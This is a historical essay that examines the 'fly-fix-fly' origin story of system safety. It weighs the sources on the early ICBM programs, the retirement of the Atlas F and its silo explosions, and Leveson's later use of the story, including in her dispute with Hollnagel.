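# The fly-fix-fly story in system safety: who told it, what the missile records show, and its use in AI alignment debates

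## What fly-fix-fly means and what the standard account claims

Fly-fix-fly is a term from aviation for learning from failure by operating a machine until something goes wrong, finding and correcting the cause, and operating the machine again. The founders of system safety offered their discipline as an alternative. Its practitioners look for the ways a design could kill people or destroy equipment before any accident happens, and they try to start while the design is still on paper. The US military formalized system safety in the 1960s, while it was building its first long-range nuclear missiles. Teachers of the subject have since explained its origin with a story in which those missiles kept blowing up and the Air Force decided it could no longer accept learning that way. The same story now appears in arguments about whether developers can make AI safe by building, testing and correcting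 it.

### One fault, handled two ways

The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) illustrates the difference with PAVE LOW, an Air Force helicopter built to fly close to the ground. If one circuit in its radar lost voltage, the radar would command the aircraft to fly at zero altitude, and the pilot would get no warning.

Under fly-fix-fly, the circuit fails one night and the helicopter flies into the ground. Investigators trace the crash to the circuit, and mechanics change it on every aircraft that has one. That fault never kills anyone again, but the fix comes only after the loss of a helicopter and probably its crew.

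A safety engineer found the fault before it caused a crash. Because two other jets, the RF-4C and the A-7D, used the same system, the engineer also checked with the people who ran those programs. The Air Force quickly barred all the aircraft from certain low-level missions until it had corrected the radar. Some of these aircraft were already flying, so the analysis came late by the discipline's own standards, but it mattered more that it came before an accident.

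In this example, the crash would be a mishap, the usual military word for an accident. The false command to descend is a hazard, which Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer and the best-known living teacher of system safety, defines informally in *Safety III* (2020) as a state of the system that can lead to a loss. Designers concentrate on hazards because, unlike the hill in front of the helicopter, they are within the designers' control. Hazard analysis is the structured search for hazards and their causes. One form of it is the fault tree, a diagram that starts from the unwanted event and works backwards. For the radar, the top of the tree might be "helicopter flies into the ground", with two conditions below it joined by AND: the radar commands zero altitude, and the pilot does not notice. Under each condition, the analyst lists the faults that could cause it, joined by OR where any one of them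 is enough.

System safety involves more than analysis. The Air Force Safety Agency defines it as the use of engineering and management methods to get the best safety that performance, time and cost allow, from first design to disposal. No design removes every hazard, so someone with authority has to accept or reject the remaining risk. The Air Force's first system safety specification also ranked the remedies. Designers should first reduce the hazard in the design itself, then add safety devices, then warnings, and only then rely on special procedures. The ban on low flying was a special procedure, used until the engineers could supply a better remedy.

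### The missiles and the story

Three families of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) matter here, all built to carry a nuclear warhead from the United States to the Soviet Union. Atlas was the first and used liquid fuel. Its last version, Atlas F, stood upright in an underground silo. Titan, a two-stage missile, began as a backup in case Atlas failed or ran late. Crews had to raise Titan I out of its silo to launch it, but they could launch Titan II from inside. Minuteman used solid fuel, which made it simpler and cheaper than Atlas or Titan.

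One Air Force organization developed all three, under a succession of names. The Air Force activated the Western Development Division on 1 July 1954 and renamed it the Air Force Ballistic Missile Division on 1 June 1957, according to the Space and Missile Systems Center's *Mission and Organization*. Its missile work passed to a new Ballistic Systems Division in the 1961 reorganization described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Organizing for the Space Age*. The organization's first commander, Brigadier General Bernard Schriever, had orders to speed up Atlas. *Ballistic Missiles*, an official history from the Space and Missile Systems Center, explains that the division did so through concurrency, which meant developing, testing, producing and deploying the missiles at the same time.

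*White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) gives the fullest short version of the standard account. On the Atlas and Titan projects, she writes, nobody was specifically assigned to safety. Each designer and manager looked after the safety of his own part, so faults where the parts met went unnoticed until too late. The missiles blew up often, and unlike earlier accidents, these could not be blamed on pilots. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles exploded in their silos within 18 months of the fleet becoming operational. Investigators found deficiencies so expensive to correct that the Air Force retired the whole weapon and hurried Minuteman into service. Fly-fix-fly had prevented repeat accidents well enough, but the Defense Department came to see it as too costly and, for nuclear weapons, unacceptable. The Air Force therefore published a system safety specification in 1962,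 and Minuteman became the first weapon with a formal safety program written into its contract. The Army and Navy followed, and in 1966 the Defense Department required such programs on all development and modification contracts.

There is a serious argument in this story. A correction made after an accident protects only against that accident, and a new, complicated weapon has many faults that nobody has encountered yet. Leveson thinks fly-fix-fly is very effective for airliners and nuclear power plants, because their basic designs change so slowly that old lessons still apply. She objects to relying on it for new, complex machines whose failures would be intolerable.

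The history that carries the argument is really six separate claims:

1. Engineers developed the early missiles by fly-fix-fly.
2. The losses of those missiles led the Air Force to system safety.
3. The Air Force withdrew Atlas F mainly because it was unsafe.
4. Minuteman's engineers designed safety into it from the start.
5. The Air Force and its contractors then gave up trial and error.
6. The new method prevented accidents that the old one would not have prevented.

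Any of these could be true while its neighbours are false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

### What would confirm or refute each claim

Claim 1 is about how engineers worked, so the relevant evidence is in test records and program histories, meaning accounts of a single weapon written from its files. Counting explosions is not enough, because rockets can fail even after careful analysis. The records would have to show that engineers launched missiles to discover faults they had made little effort to find beforehand. Leveson's later work makes the simple form of the claim harder to defend. In *Safety-III* (2026), she argues that no industry in the past 150 years has relied mainly on studying accidents after they happened. Her 2020 paper traces the practice of defining hazards first and then designing them out to an American safety standard of 1914. Perhaps the missile builders did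 try to prevent accidents, but informally and with nobody in charge of the effort. That would fit her description of the Atlas and Titan projects, but "fly-fix-fly" would then be a poor name for what they were doing.

The best evidence for claim 2 would be memoranda in which the people who set up the first safety offices gave their reasons. Without these, dates can at least rule out some causes. According to the Air Force Safety Agency, the Ballistic Missile Division's system safety office opened in July 1960, and the office's specification was first published in April 1962. The Atlas F silo explosions came after both, so only earlier losses can have prompted either. The agency also says that system safety began in the 1940s as a grass-roots movement of engineers dissatisfied with the way aircraft were made safe. By that account, the missile programs funded an existing idea and wrote it into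 contracts.

Claim 3 is about why Atlas F was retired, which only the papers of the people who retired it can establish. Accident reports can show only that the missile was dangerous. Secondary accounts give different reasons for its retirement. Leveson, citing a 1971 textbook, writes that the missile served less than two years "primarily because of safety deficiencies". The Space and Missile Systems Center groups Atlas with Titan I as older, less efficient and less economical than their replacements, and does not mention safety. Manning, in *Air Force history of ICBM development, safeguarding America*, calls the liquid-fuel silos extremely dangerous and hard to maintain, but also says Atlas rapidly became obsolete once Minuteman arrived. These reasons are compatible, so the claim that Atlas F was retired "mainly" for safety needs documentary evidence.

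Testing claim 4 requires documents that Minuteman's designers and reviewers wrote at the time. The doubtful part of the claim is "from the start". Minuteman first flew on 1 February 1961. The U.S. Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961), a file on the missile's "flexibility and safety", includes a memorandum on that subject from the Secretary of Defense dated 14 July 1961. The program director made system safety a contract deliverable only in the fall of 1962, about when the Strategic Air Command, which operated the missiles, received its first two groups of them, on 11 December. Engineers may well have been designing against accidents for years before the contract required it, but the contract cannot show that.

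A rule requiring hazard analysis is weak evidence for claim 5, since people can follow it and still learn from failures as before. Later test programs, accident investigations and modification records would be better evidence. The Air Force Safety Agency says that identify-analyze-control has replaced fly-fix-fly. Yet it lists using lessons from other systems among the objectives of a safety program, and it estimates that the F-14 fighter, whose airframe had such a program, needed 66 safety changes costing at least $110 million between 1973 and 1982. Leveson wrote in a 2003 paper that system safety emphasizes analysis "rather than" past experience, but in *An Introduction to System Safety* she wrote "in addition to".

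Claim 6 is the hardest to test, because it is about accidents that did not happen. The ideal source would compare similar machines with and without the program, and the Air Force Safety Agency offers something close. The Navy's F-4, which had no formal program, suffered 9.52 accidents from material failure per 100,000 flight hours, against 5.77 for the F-14. The agency warns that this proves nothing, since the two aircraft also differed in technology, contractors and operating conditions. Cases like the radar circuit are more persuasive to read, but they show only that a safety engineer found the fault first, and a test pilot or a mechanic might have found it a month later.

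### Two meanings of fly-fix-fly

The phrase covers two practices that the literature often treats as one. One is learning from accidents that happen once a machine is in use. In Leveson's 2003 description of this practice, investigators reconstruct an accident, somebody acts to prevent a repeat, and the remedy eventually passes into standards and regulations. The other is learning from failures in development tests, when the builders expect trouble and can keep people at a safe distance.

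In her 2020 paper, Leveson uses the phrase in both senses. She first applies it to early aviation, when experiment was the only way to learn, and adds that engineers today confine such experiments to test pilots and rigs such as wind tunnels. A few pages later, she uses it to mean accident investigation. *The History of System Safety*, the opening chapter of a current textbook, combines the two senses in one sentence about correcting problems that appeared when a product was "in use or at least in a testing phase". Braman (2018), in *History of System Safety*, uses almost the same words.

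Minuteman shows the problem with this merger. The *Cape Canaveral Chronology* (2016) reports that the Air Force first tried to launch a Minuteman from an underground silo at the Cape on 30 August 1961, and that the missile exploded immediately after ignition. Eleven weeks later, another Minuteman left the same silo and flew 2,993 nautical miles. So the program that supposedly replaced fly-fix-fly still had test failures and then flew again. These tests count against claim 5 if "trial and error" includes development testing. They don't show whether the Air Force was content to wait for an accident with an armed missile on alert.

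Even if the Atlas F explosions proved that waiting for accidents in service was ruinous, it would not follow that test failures were a bad way to learn. The Thor, a shorter-range missile from the same Air Force division, failed in its first three launch attempts in 1957, according to the dates in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ten Crucial Years’ Highlights of the USAF Missile Program*. It flew successfully that September, and by 1960 the Air Force had finished deploying it in England.

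The Atlas F losses are hard to classify because the missiles blew up during what Leveson calls operational testing. The missiles had already been handed over to the units that would fire them and were being tested in their launch silos. The losses were therefore closer to accidents in service than to failures on a test range.

### People and documents by date

Most of these dates come from the Air Force Safety Agency and from Leveson's 2003 paper.

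- **1946:** Amos Wood and William Stieglitz, papers on aircraft safety to the Institute of Aeronautical Sciences; Stieglitz's in print in 1948.
- **1954:** C. O. Miller, a paper that may contain the first use of the term "system safety".
- **July 1960:** system safety office at the Ballistic Missile Division.
- **July 1961:** Fletcher Committee papers on Minuteman.
- **April 1962:** BSD Exhibit 62-41, the first system safety specification for missiles. (The agency's handbook also gives April 1960, which cannot be right for a document of the Ballistic Systems Division, founded in 1961.)
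- **September 1963:** MIL-S-38130, the Air Force specification that extended the requirement to aircraft, spacecraft and electronics.
- **June 1965:** system safety symposium of Boeing and the University of Washington, with a paper by G. F. Ruff and G. P. Haviland on the Air Force's early efforts.
- **Mid-1969:** MIL-STD-882, the standard for all the services.
- **1971:** William P. Rogers, *Introduction to System Safety Engineering*.
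- **1972:** Willie Hammer, *Product Safety Management and Engineering*.
- **1984 and 1987:** Air Force Space Division, system safety handbook for acquisition managers.
- **1995:** Nancy Leveson, *Safeware*.

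## Who wrote the account and whom they cited

Nearly everyone who has told the fly-fix-fly story in print worked in system safety, and many belonged to the same small professional society. They also relied on one another for facts. The Air Force Safety Agency took most of the early history in its handbook from papers that two of the society's presidents wrote in 1965 and 1966. The handbook's version doesn't mention Atlas missiles exploding. Those explosions appear in Leveson's version, which comes from her textbook *Safeware* (1995) and which she has reused, with changes, ever since.

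### Aircraft engineers before the missiles

William Stieglitz, an engineer in the aircraft industry, read his paper *Engineering for Safety* to the Institute of Aeronautical Sciences in September 1946, years before anyone had built an ICBM, so none of the six claims can be his. He wanted every aircraft manufacturer to have a safety group with the same standing as its stress or aerodynamics group. In the passages that the Air Force Safety Agency reprints, he argued that an ordinary engineer could no more keep up with everything known about safety than be an expert aerodynamicist. He admitted that such a group would have trouble showing results, because when an accident does not happen, nobody can prove that a particular design feature prevented it.

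Stieglitz wrote that engineers must design safety into airplanes just as they do performance, stability and structural integrity. Leveson used almost the same words in 2003, but presented them as the opinion of "many" flight engineers who disagreed when the Air Force blamed its accidents on pilots. In 2020 she added a citation to Stieglitz but still attributed the opinion to "many" engineers.

C. O. Miller influenced the written history more than anyone else of the founding generation. His 1954 paper, *Applying Lessons Learned from Accident Investigations to Design Through a Systems Safety Concept*, may contain the first use of "system safety". The title suggests that Miller wanted designers to make better use of accident reports, which sounds more like an improved fly-fix-fly than a replacement for it. The Air Force Safety Agency describes early system safety as a call to apply the lessons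 of accident investigations and, in the next sentence, as a product of dissatisfaction with fly-fix-fly.

Miller was one of the founders of system safety. By 1963 he was the technical lead of the aviation safety school at the University of Southern California (USC), and in 1966 he became president of the System Safety Society. He later directed the aviation bureau of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. John Reed, the board's chairman at the time, said in a 1973 speech that Miller was firmly committed to system safety in the board's own work. The society has reprinted the speech as *Keynote Address Delivered to the 1st International System Safety Symposium* (Reed, 2023).

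In August 1966 Miller finished a report at USC, *The Role of System Safety in Aerospace Management*. The Air Force Safety Agency cites it for most of its account of the years before 1960, including the papers by Wood and Stieglitz, the flight safety research office that the Air Force opened in 1950, and the safety conferences that the Air Force held with industry from 1954. The agency also cites it for the first numerical system safety analysis, which engineers began in 1958 for Dyna-Soar, a piloted space glider, because a crew in space would be so hard to rescue. In this chronology, system safety is well under way before the Ballistic Missile Division opens its safety office.

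The agency also cites Miller's report for the claim that a revised specification allowed the Minuteman program to continue proving the worth of system safety. The revision dates from June 1966, only two months before the report, so Miller could hardly have known how well it worked. Perhaps he had evidence that Minuteman's safety program had been useful before then, but the agency does not repeat it.

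Jerome Lederer was more of an organizer. He ran the Flight Safety Foundation, whose seminars brought engineers, operators and managers together, and Miller gave his 1954 paper at one of them. After a fire in an Apollo spacecraft killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA hired Lederer to run safety for human spaceflight and then for the whole agency. Leveson quotes his 1968 description of system safety, which covers hardware as well as the motivation of designers, relations between staff and management, and public sentiment. She does not use him as a source on the missiles.

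### The sources of the missile story

Leveson relies on a handful of texts for the missile years. Her explanation of concurrency and her account of the Atlas F's retirement come from Rodgers's *Introduction to system safety engineering* (1971), a 130-page book in a publisher's series on systems engineering. Leveson and the Air Force Safety Agency both spell his name "Rogers", which makes the book harder to find. It is unclear what job Rodgers held, and whether he had seen Air Force files or was repeating what people in the field told each other.

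Willie Hammer worked for Hughes Aircraft, a defense contractor, and proposed the society's first small symposium. Leveson takes her figures for aircraft losses from him. The Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966, and 8,547 people died in them, including 3,822 pilots. She cites his 1972 book for these figures in 2003 and a 1980 book in 2020. In 2020 she also relies on Hammer for the dangers of liquid-fuel missiles, which had some liquids as cold as –320°F, gases at 6,000 pounds per square inch, and highly toxic and corrosive propellants. Any engineer could check these facts, and they make frequent explosions plausible, but they aren't evidence of why the Air Force changed its methods.

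The only official source is a handbook that the Air Force's Space Division wrote for acquisition managers, the officials who buy weapons. Leveson quotes the 1984 edition in 2003 and cites the 1987 edition in 2020. She cites Miller again, this time a 1985 text, for the more general statement that the Defense Department created its own approach to safety after the Second World War.

Leveson came to the subject later than any of these people. By 2020 she had worked in safety engineering for 40 years, so she started around 1980, long after the last Atlas F had left its silo. She has extensive experience in accident investigation and helped write major reports on the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, the Texas City refinery explosion and the Deepwater Horizon blowout. For the missile accidents, though, she cites other people's books.

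Lieutenant Colonel James LaMarca edited the Air Force Safety Agency's handbook, which first came out in September 1991. The section on the origins of system safety cites nothing later than 1990, so he probably wrote it before *Safeware* existed. He lists Rodgers and the Space Division handbook among his references but does not mention the silo explosions. He presents fly-fix-fly as a general way of designing systems and illustrates it with a small diagram of the words "fly", "fix" and "fly". His source for the first specification is the 1965 paper by Ruff and Haviland. George Haviland, an Air Force major, was president of the society in 1964–65.

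Recent textbooks add little. One current textbook defines fly-fix-fly in almost the same words as a history of the subject by Gary Braman, who was president of the society from 2011 to 2013. Leveson's *An Introduction to System Safety Engineering* again starts from the framing and lessons of *Safeware*.

The table refers to the six claims by number: (1) fly-fix-fly built the early missiles, (2) their losses led to system safety, (3) the Air Force withdrew Atlas F mainly for safety, (4) Minuteman had safety designed in from the start, (5) trial and error then ended, and (6) the new method prevented accidents. Where a text matters mainly because a later writer cites it, the table shows how that writer uses it.

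| Text | Author's role | Claims | Source behind them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stieglitz, 1946 | Aircraft engineer, early advocate of safety groups | None | His own argument |
| Miller, 1954 | Air safety specialist | None | Accident investigations, by its title |
| Ruff and Haviland, 1965 | Haviland: Air Force major, society president | None; history of the first specification | None that the Air Force Safety Agency repeats |
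| Miller, 1966 | USC teacher, society president | 6, for Minuteman | None that the Air Force Safety Agency repeats |
| Rodgers, 1971 | Textbook author | 3 | A bibliography; Leveson names no document from it |
| Hammer, 1972 and 1980 | Engineer at Hughes Aircraft, active in the society | None; aircraft losses, dangerous propellants | None that Leveson repeats |
| Space Division handbook, 1984 and 1987 | Air Force office advising weapon buyers | Accidents used to support 2 | No accident report in the passage that Leveson quotes |
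| Miller, 1985 | Former accident investigator | Background to 2 | None that Leveson repeats |
| *Safeware*, 1995, and the white paper of 2003 | Leveson, MIT engineer and teacher | 1, 2, 3 and 5; 4 only as a contract | Rodgers, Hammer, Space Division |
| *Air Force System Safety Handbook*, 2000 | Air Force Safety Agency, which promotes the discipline | 1 for systems in general; 4 only as a contract; 5; 6 with a warning | Miller (1966), Ruff and Haviland, an Army handbook of 1990 |
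| NASA magazine article | Leveson, adviser to NASA | 2; 4 only as a contract | None |
| *Safety III*, 2020 | Leveson | 1, 2, 3 and 5; 6 in general terms | Rodgers, Hammer, Miller (1985), Space Division |
| Braman, 2018, and a current textbook chapter | Braman: society president | 1 for products in general | Nearly identical wording in the two |

### Four missiles out of 71

Leveson's sentence about the four explosions in 18 months is nearly the same in her 2003 paper, her 2020 paper and her article for NASA's magazine. She cites no source for the numbers in any of them. She took parts of the 2003 paper, and much of the history in the 2020 one, from *Safeware*, so the repetition adds no support.

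The closest thing to a source is the Space Division handbook, which Leveson quotes in 2003, straight after the sentence, as a description of several of these accidents. The passage covers three. In the first, the designers of a silo elevator had planned its counterweights only for raising a fueled missile to the surface. When a test ended without a launch, the crew had to lower the missile, still full of propellant, to drain it. The drive held until the last five feet, and then the missile fell. "Very suddenly, the 40-foot diameter silo was altered to about 100-foot diameter," the handbook says. In another silo, somebody decided to continue a test despite a dangerous amount of oxygen in the air, and the fire destroyed a missile and much of the silo. In the third accident, one fault in a hydraulic system let a 120-ton door fall, killing five people.

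Only two of these accidents destroyed a missile. The passage gives no missile type, site or date, and since Titan I crews also had to raise their missile before firing it, the elevator accident may not involve an Atlas F. The passage also doesn't include the figures of 71 missiles and 18 months. The account can therefore be traced only to Leveson's own sentence and a management handbook from some twenty years after the events, not to an accident report. The joke about the silo's diameter sounds like something from a lecture, and the story may have spread that way. The count may still be right, but checking it will require Air Force records.

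The test in the oxygen-filled silo is poor evidence for the story that people working on the missiles learned of dangers only when something exploded, because it went ahead "against the safety engineer's advice". Leveson writes that the early missile projects gave nobody specific responsibility for safety, yet this test had a safety engineer, who had foreseen the fire. He or she may have belonged to the test site and not to the design project. Either way, the engineer had identified the hazard but lacked the authority to stop the test, which is a good argument for the management controls that the Air Force later wrote into contracts.

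The account of the launch failures also changed. The 1984 handbook lists their causes as reversed gyros, reversed electrical plugs, skipped steps and managers who pressed on because of the schedule. In 2020 Leveson, citing the 1987 edition, added inadequate requirements and single-point failures. But the single-point failure in the 1984 text caused the door to fall, which had nothing to do with a launch. Either the Air Force rewrote the passage between editions, or Leveson mixed the silo accidents in with the launch failures when she summarized it.

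### The retirement of the missile

In 2003 Leveson supported the statement about the retirement with a footnote to Rodgers. In 2020 she cited him again and added that the Air Force had planned to keep the weapon for at least ten years. The sourcing goes back one step further than it does for the explosions, but it ends at a safety textbook, not a retirement order, a budget paper or an accident report. Rodgers may well have listed such a document in his bibliography, but Leveson does not cite it.

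Her wording became stronger between the two papers. The 2003 passage really describes a decision about cost. Investigators found safety deficiencies, the repairs were expensive, and a newer missile was on its way. An air force that badly needed the old missile might have paid for the repairs. In the 2020 paper, she writes that the missile left service "primarily because of safety deficiencies". This wording gives safety more weight than the other reasons, and Rodgers is her only source for that judgment.

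Leveson left the retirement out of the NASA article. A caption there mentions that the missiles later became part of NASA's fleet of launchers, so "retired" meant retired as a weapon. There is little reason to read much into the omission, since the article is only five pages long and is mostly about what NASA should do next, and she made the claim again in her 2020 paper.

### What the phrase refers to

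The NASA article also omits the phrase "fly-fix-fly". It says each designer used to be responsible for the reliability of one component or subsystem, whereas the 2003 paper says each was responsible for safety. The change suits the article, because Leveson goes on to argue that reliable parts can still form an unsafe whole. She also attributes more to the losses than the 2003 paper does, writing that they led to systems engineering as well as system safety, though a caption calls the explosions only "one of the signals" that system safety was necessary.

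Leveson dates fly-fix-fly differently in her two longer papers. In 2003 she described it as a current method in the commercial aircraft industry, where manufacturers set a reliability target for each component, added backups, and used "careful fly-fix-fly approaches" to remove the causes of past accidents. In 2020 she applied the phrase to both early flight and the missile era, and wrote that fly-fix-fly was no longer the main approach in aviation "except for very new concepts".

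Leveson described the method in 2003 as suited to old designs and dangerous for new ones, but in 2020 as surviving mainly for new ones. Both statements can be true if the first is about accidents in service and the second is about experiments. But she does not point out the change, and a reader could conclude from her work that fly-fix-fly ended with the pioneers of flight, ended in the 1960s, or never ended.

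Her account of airliners changes much less than her label for it. In 2020 she still writes that engineers improved many features of aircraft after accidents had shown their assumptions to be wrong, but she no longer calls this fly-fix-fly. The contract that made Minuteman the first weapon with a formal safety program is prominent in 2003 and in the NASA article, but absent from the history in the 2020 paper.

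### A society, a specification and a source of money

On 4 December 1963, soon after the Air Force extended its safety specification beyond missiles, about 40 people came to USC at Miller's invitation to hear about a course the university was running under an Air Force contract. They included students, Air Force safety staff and representatives of the local aerospace companies. The course was for people who held or would soon hold safety jobs on aerospace projects and would have to carry out the new specification.

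After Miller spoke, Roger Lockwood, another teacher at the school, announced that he had obtained a California charter for an Aerospace System Safety Society, with himself as president. Anyone could join for $2. Ten people signed up and paid, and within months there were 30 members. *Notes on Society History* (Gordon, 2014) gives this account. Rex Gordon, the society's historian, could identify the first members from Lockwood's record of their dues. The society, now called the International System Safety Society, dates its founding to 1 December 1963 in one part of its official history and to 1962 in another. Because its members disagree about that date, they may also be wrong about dates in the missile program.

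The founders openly acknowledged that the military specification had brought money for their work. George Peters, who became involved in 1960 and later served as president, recalled in *A Personal Perspective on System Safety* (1996) that a few people working with the Air Force wrote the first program descriptions, and that their specifications "provided money for specialized groups". Donald Layton, who edited the society's magazine, was blunter in *Hazarding an Opinion* (1970). He explained that safety work had been "nice to have" until the specification put it into contracts and companies could pay for it out of something other than overhead. Companies always try to cut overhead, the general expense they spread across all their work, but the customer pays for tasks in the contract.

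Safety work cost little by the standards of weapon programs. According to the Air Force Safety Agency, the contractor's safety work on the F-14 fighter cost about $5 million over ten years. Most programs need one or two safety people in the government's office and four or five at the contractor at peak, though a very large one such as the B-1B bomber might have 30 or 40 in all. The requirement wasn't going to make any company rich, but it mattered a great deal to the engineers whose jobs it paid for, and by 1973 the society had more than 700 members.

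They had reason to keep defending it. In 1994 Defense Secretary William Perry replaced the military standards with commercial ones, and according to Leveson the safety standard came back only in a watered-down form. She was writing in 2003, soon after the Air Force Safety Agency had revised its handbook to fit the new version. In her NASA article, Leveson warns that the agency has let many of its system safety practices lapse and will need them again for Constellation, its program to return people to the Moon. In all these texts, the history serves as an argument for keeping or restoring the discipline.

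### The dispute with Hollnagel

Leveson used the history most combatively in 2020, in a paper of more than a hundred pages replying to Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher with degrees in psychology. In a 2014 book, Hollnagel had divided the subject into Safety-I and Safety-II. Safety-I was his name for existing practice, which he thought was preoccupied with what goes wrong and reacted to accidents. Safety-II would study what goes right, including how people adapt their work to keep it going. Leveson replied that in 40 years she had never come across an industry that worked the way he described as Safety-I.

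Her case relies heavily on history. She quotes John Cooper, who told the American Society of Mechanical Engineers in 1891 that it is easy to invent protective devices "after the harm is done" and that a wiser engineer foresees the danger. She then traces the idea of designing out hazards through the early safety standards to the missiles. If the Defense Department gave up on fly-fix-fly in the missile era, Hollnagel is criticizing a practice that the most advanced engineers abandoned two generations ago. She suggests he had not heard of their alternative because they developed it in the United States, on secret weapons.

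She also uses history to present Safety-II as a step backwards, because she thinks it leaves operators to cope with hazards that designers should have removed. In her best example, about 16,000 American railroad workers died between 1888 and 1894 while coupling cars by hand, and managers insisted that the only remedy was for workers to be more careful. Congress then required automatic couplers, and by 1896 the death rate had fallen by 35 percent. This is good evidence that changing a machine can work better than telling its users to be careful. It is also a case of fixing a hazard after thousands of deaths, when the couplers had been available for years.

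Leveson agrees with what Hollnagel's book says about workplace safety, the separate field that deals with injuries to people at work, where investigators do tend to blame workers for ignoring procedures. She objects that he mistakes the habits of that field for those of engineers. He also wrote that because Safety-I concentrates on preventing bad outcomes, safety competes with productivity. She responds by citing an early study of 20 industries, covering more than 50 billion hours of work, which found that production rose along with safety. The finding counts against a general conflict between the two, although well-run factories might be better at both.

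Her most frequent complaint is that Hollnagel offers hardly any citations or examples. That is a fair standard, but her own sentence about the 71 missiles does not meet it. She also writes that the military has used system safety for 70 years, which dates it to about 1950. An early date helps her argument against Hollnagel, but it means that explosions in the silos of the 1960s cannot have given rise to system safety. Hollnagel could have quoted her own description of airliner design in 2003, with its reliability targets and careful fly-fix-fly.

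These slips do little to support Hollnagel's side. Leveson needs to show only that many engineers looked for hazards before accidents happened, and the Air Force's 1962 specification is strong evidence that at least one large customer demanded this. Her objection to "Safety-I" as a description of all safety engineering would stand even if she dropped the Atlas F from the paper.

### What the tellers knew and what they stood to gain

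Some of the society's early members had worked on the missiles. In April 1963, Rex Gordon and a co-author wrote a study of the hazards of handling Atlas ignition devices. *Engineering Safety into Missile-Space Systems* (Gordon, 1964) cites that study and a collection of missile design briefs from the Air Force's safety inspectors at Norton Air Force Base. Gallant's *Safety engineering for the man* described possible safety problems of the Atlas to a conference of the Air Force and its contractors. Peters edited the society's magazine while he worked at Rocketdyne, a maker of rocket engines. People like these could read reports and talk to investigators whom no historian could have reached at the time. They may have left out some references because of secrecy.

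But not everyone with this experience told the story that later became standard. Peters explains the rise of system safety without mentioning any explosions. He writes that engineers had known for a hundred years that removing a hazard from the design was better than relying on guards, procedures or warnings. They also had the techniques, but used them haphazardly until missiles and spacecraft required greater assurance and the Air Force began to pay. Layton likewise describes a growing recognition in the late 1950s that safety belonged to the whole system, followed by a specification. Both were writing short essays, so the omission may not mean they thought the explosions unimportant. Still, their version is less dramatic than Leveson's, and Peters had first-hand experience of the period.

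These people gained from the story, which is a reason to check it. Their gain can't settle whether the story is true, because the same number of missiles blew up whether or not anybody later built a career on it. The people with the most to gain from a story, such as defenders of a neglected subject, are often also the ones who took the trouble to find out what happened.

Self-interest is more likely to have biased the explanations in the account than the events it reports. Inventing an explosion would have been risky while thousands of people who had worked on the Atlas were still alive to object. An explanation can be biased without anyone being dishonest. A safety engineer who sees the accident file but not the budget for the replacement missile may sincerely conclude that the old one was retired for safety reasons. That claim about the Atlas F is one such explanation. Others are that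 losses led the Air Force to system safety and that the new method prevented accidents, on which the value of the whole profession depends.

The people who told the story sometimes wrote things that did not help their case. Stieglitz conceded that nobody could prove a safety group's successes, and the Air Force Safety Agency declined to treat the F-14's better accident record as proof of anything. In 1973, in another column for the society's magazine, Layton described sitting on an airliner beside a man who was in charge of part of one of his company's products. The man had never heard of system safety, although his company had a system safety program and had supplied national officers to the society.

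## The Atlas F silo explosions and the missile's retirement

The Atlas F explosions that Leveson counts did happen. Senators questioned Air Force officers and contractors about them on 8 July and 14 August 1964, and the government published the unclassified testimony as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Series of Explosions of Air Force's Atlas F Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (1964). Simpson (2006), in *LOX and RP-1*, used that testimony to reconstruct each accident for the newsletter of an association of Air Force missile crews. The safety texts' figures agree fairly well with Simpson's account, but the claim that the Air Force withdrew the missile mainly because it was unsafe has much weaker support. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara retired two other kinds of missile in the same decision, and the Air Force had approved retiring one of them before the first Atlas F exploded.

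### Four exercises that ended in explosions

The Atlas F was stored in its silo already fueled with kerosene. It also needed liquid oxygen, which crews could load only just before launch because, at –297°F, it starts to boil away as soon as it is in the tank. The Strategic Air Command had crews rehearse this to test the missiles' reliability. A crew removed the warhead, pumped in 18,600 gallons of liquid oxygen above 12,000 gallons of kerosene, raised the missile to the surface on an elevator and simulated a launch. Then they lowered the missile and drained the oxygen. All four explosions happened during these exercises, three at silos of Walker Air Force Base in New Mexico and one at a silo of Altus Air Force Base in Oklahoma. Each explosion destroyed the missile and wrecked the silo, but nobody was hurt.

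On 1 June 1963, the crew at Walker's site 1 had finished a successful rehearsal and was draining the oxygen when an indicator showed that the drain valve was no longer fully open. Technicians went to check, but pressure inside the silo held the last door shut. Sparks appeared on a television monitor, the power failed, and the silo exploded. Investigators narrowed the cause to either oily contamination in the oxygen or broken bolts that had let part of a filter move and rub until it started a fire. The Air Force then introduced the first rule requiring crews to test the oxygen at the site for contamination.

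The second explosion, on 13 February 1964, came during an inspection of Walker's site 5. As the missile rose, between 5 and 50 gallons of kerosene spilled into the silo. The inspectors gave the exercise a passing grade and left while the crew was still dealing with the spill. An officer then had the crew cut off an electrical circuit labeled nonessential. That circuit powered the cooling pumps for the diesel generators, the silo's main exhaust fan and the pump for its fire sprays. A generator overheated and ignited the kerosene vapor, and the fire burned through wiring that controlled the missile's oxygen valve. The valve opened, and liquid oxygen poured into the silo.

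Kane (1999), a technician on the crew in the control center, described that morning in *579th SMS*. No emergency checklist covered the situation, so the crew improvised some of its procedures. The order to cut the circuit was meant to remove power from sockets that could have ignited the vapor, and nobody in the room realized what else it would do. Kane was walking down the tunnel to the silo in an asbestos suit when the lights began to dim. He remembers a visiting colonel giving the order, but the investigators held the squadron commander responsible. He also heard that flying debris, not fire, had cut the wiring. Besides human error, the investigators found design faults in a wiring panel and in the line that should have drained the kerosene. The Air Force had crews drain that line for 20 minutes before later exercises, and engineers designed a valve to stop the line leaking.

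Less than four weeks later, on 9 March, the elevator at Walker's site 2 stuck after lifting a loaded missile about three feet. The air in the silo already held too much oxygen, so the crew kept a vent on the missile's oxygen tank closed. Pressure in the tank rose for more than an hour, until the vent opened by itself and sprayed liquid oxygen over the cables that held up the platform. The cables broke, and the missile fell back down, rupturing the wall between its oxygen and its fuel. The investigators called the decision to keep the vent closed an error of judgment.

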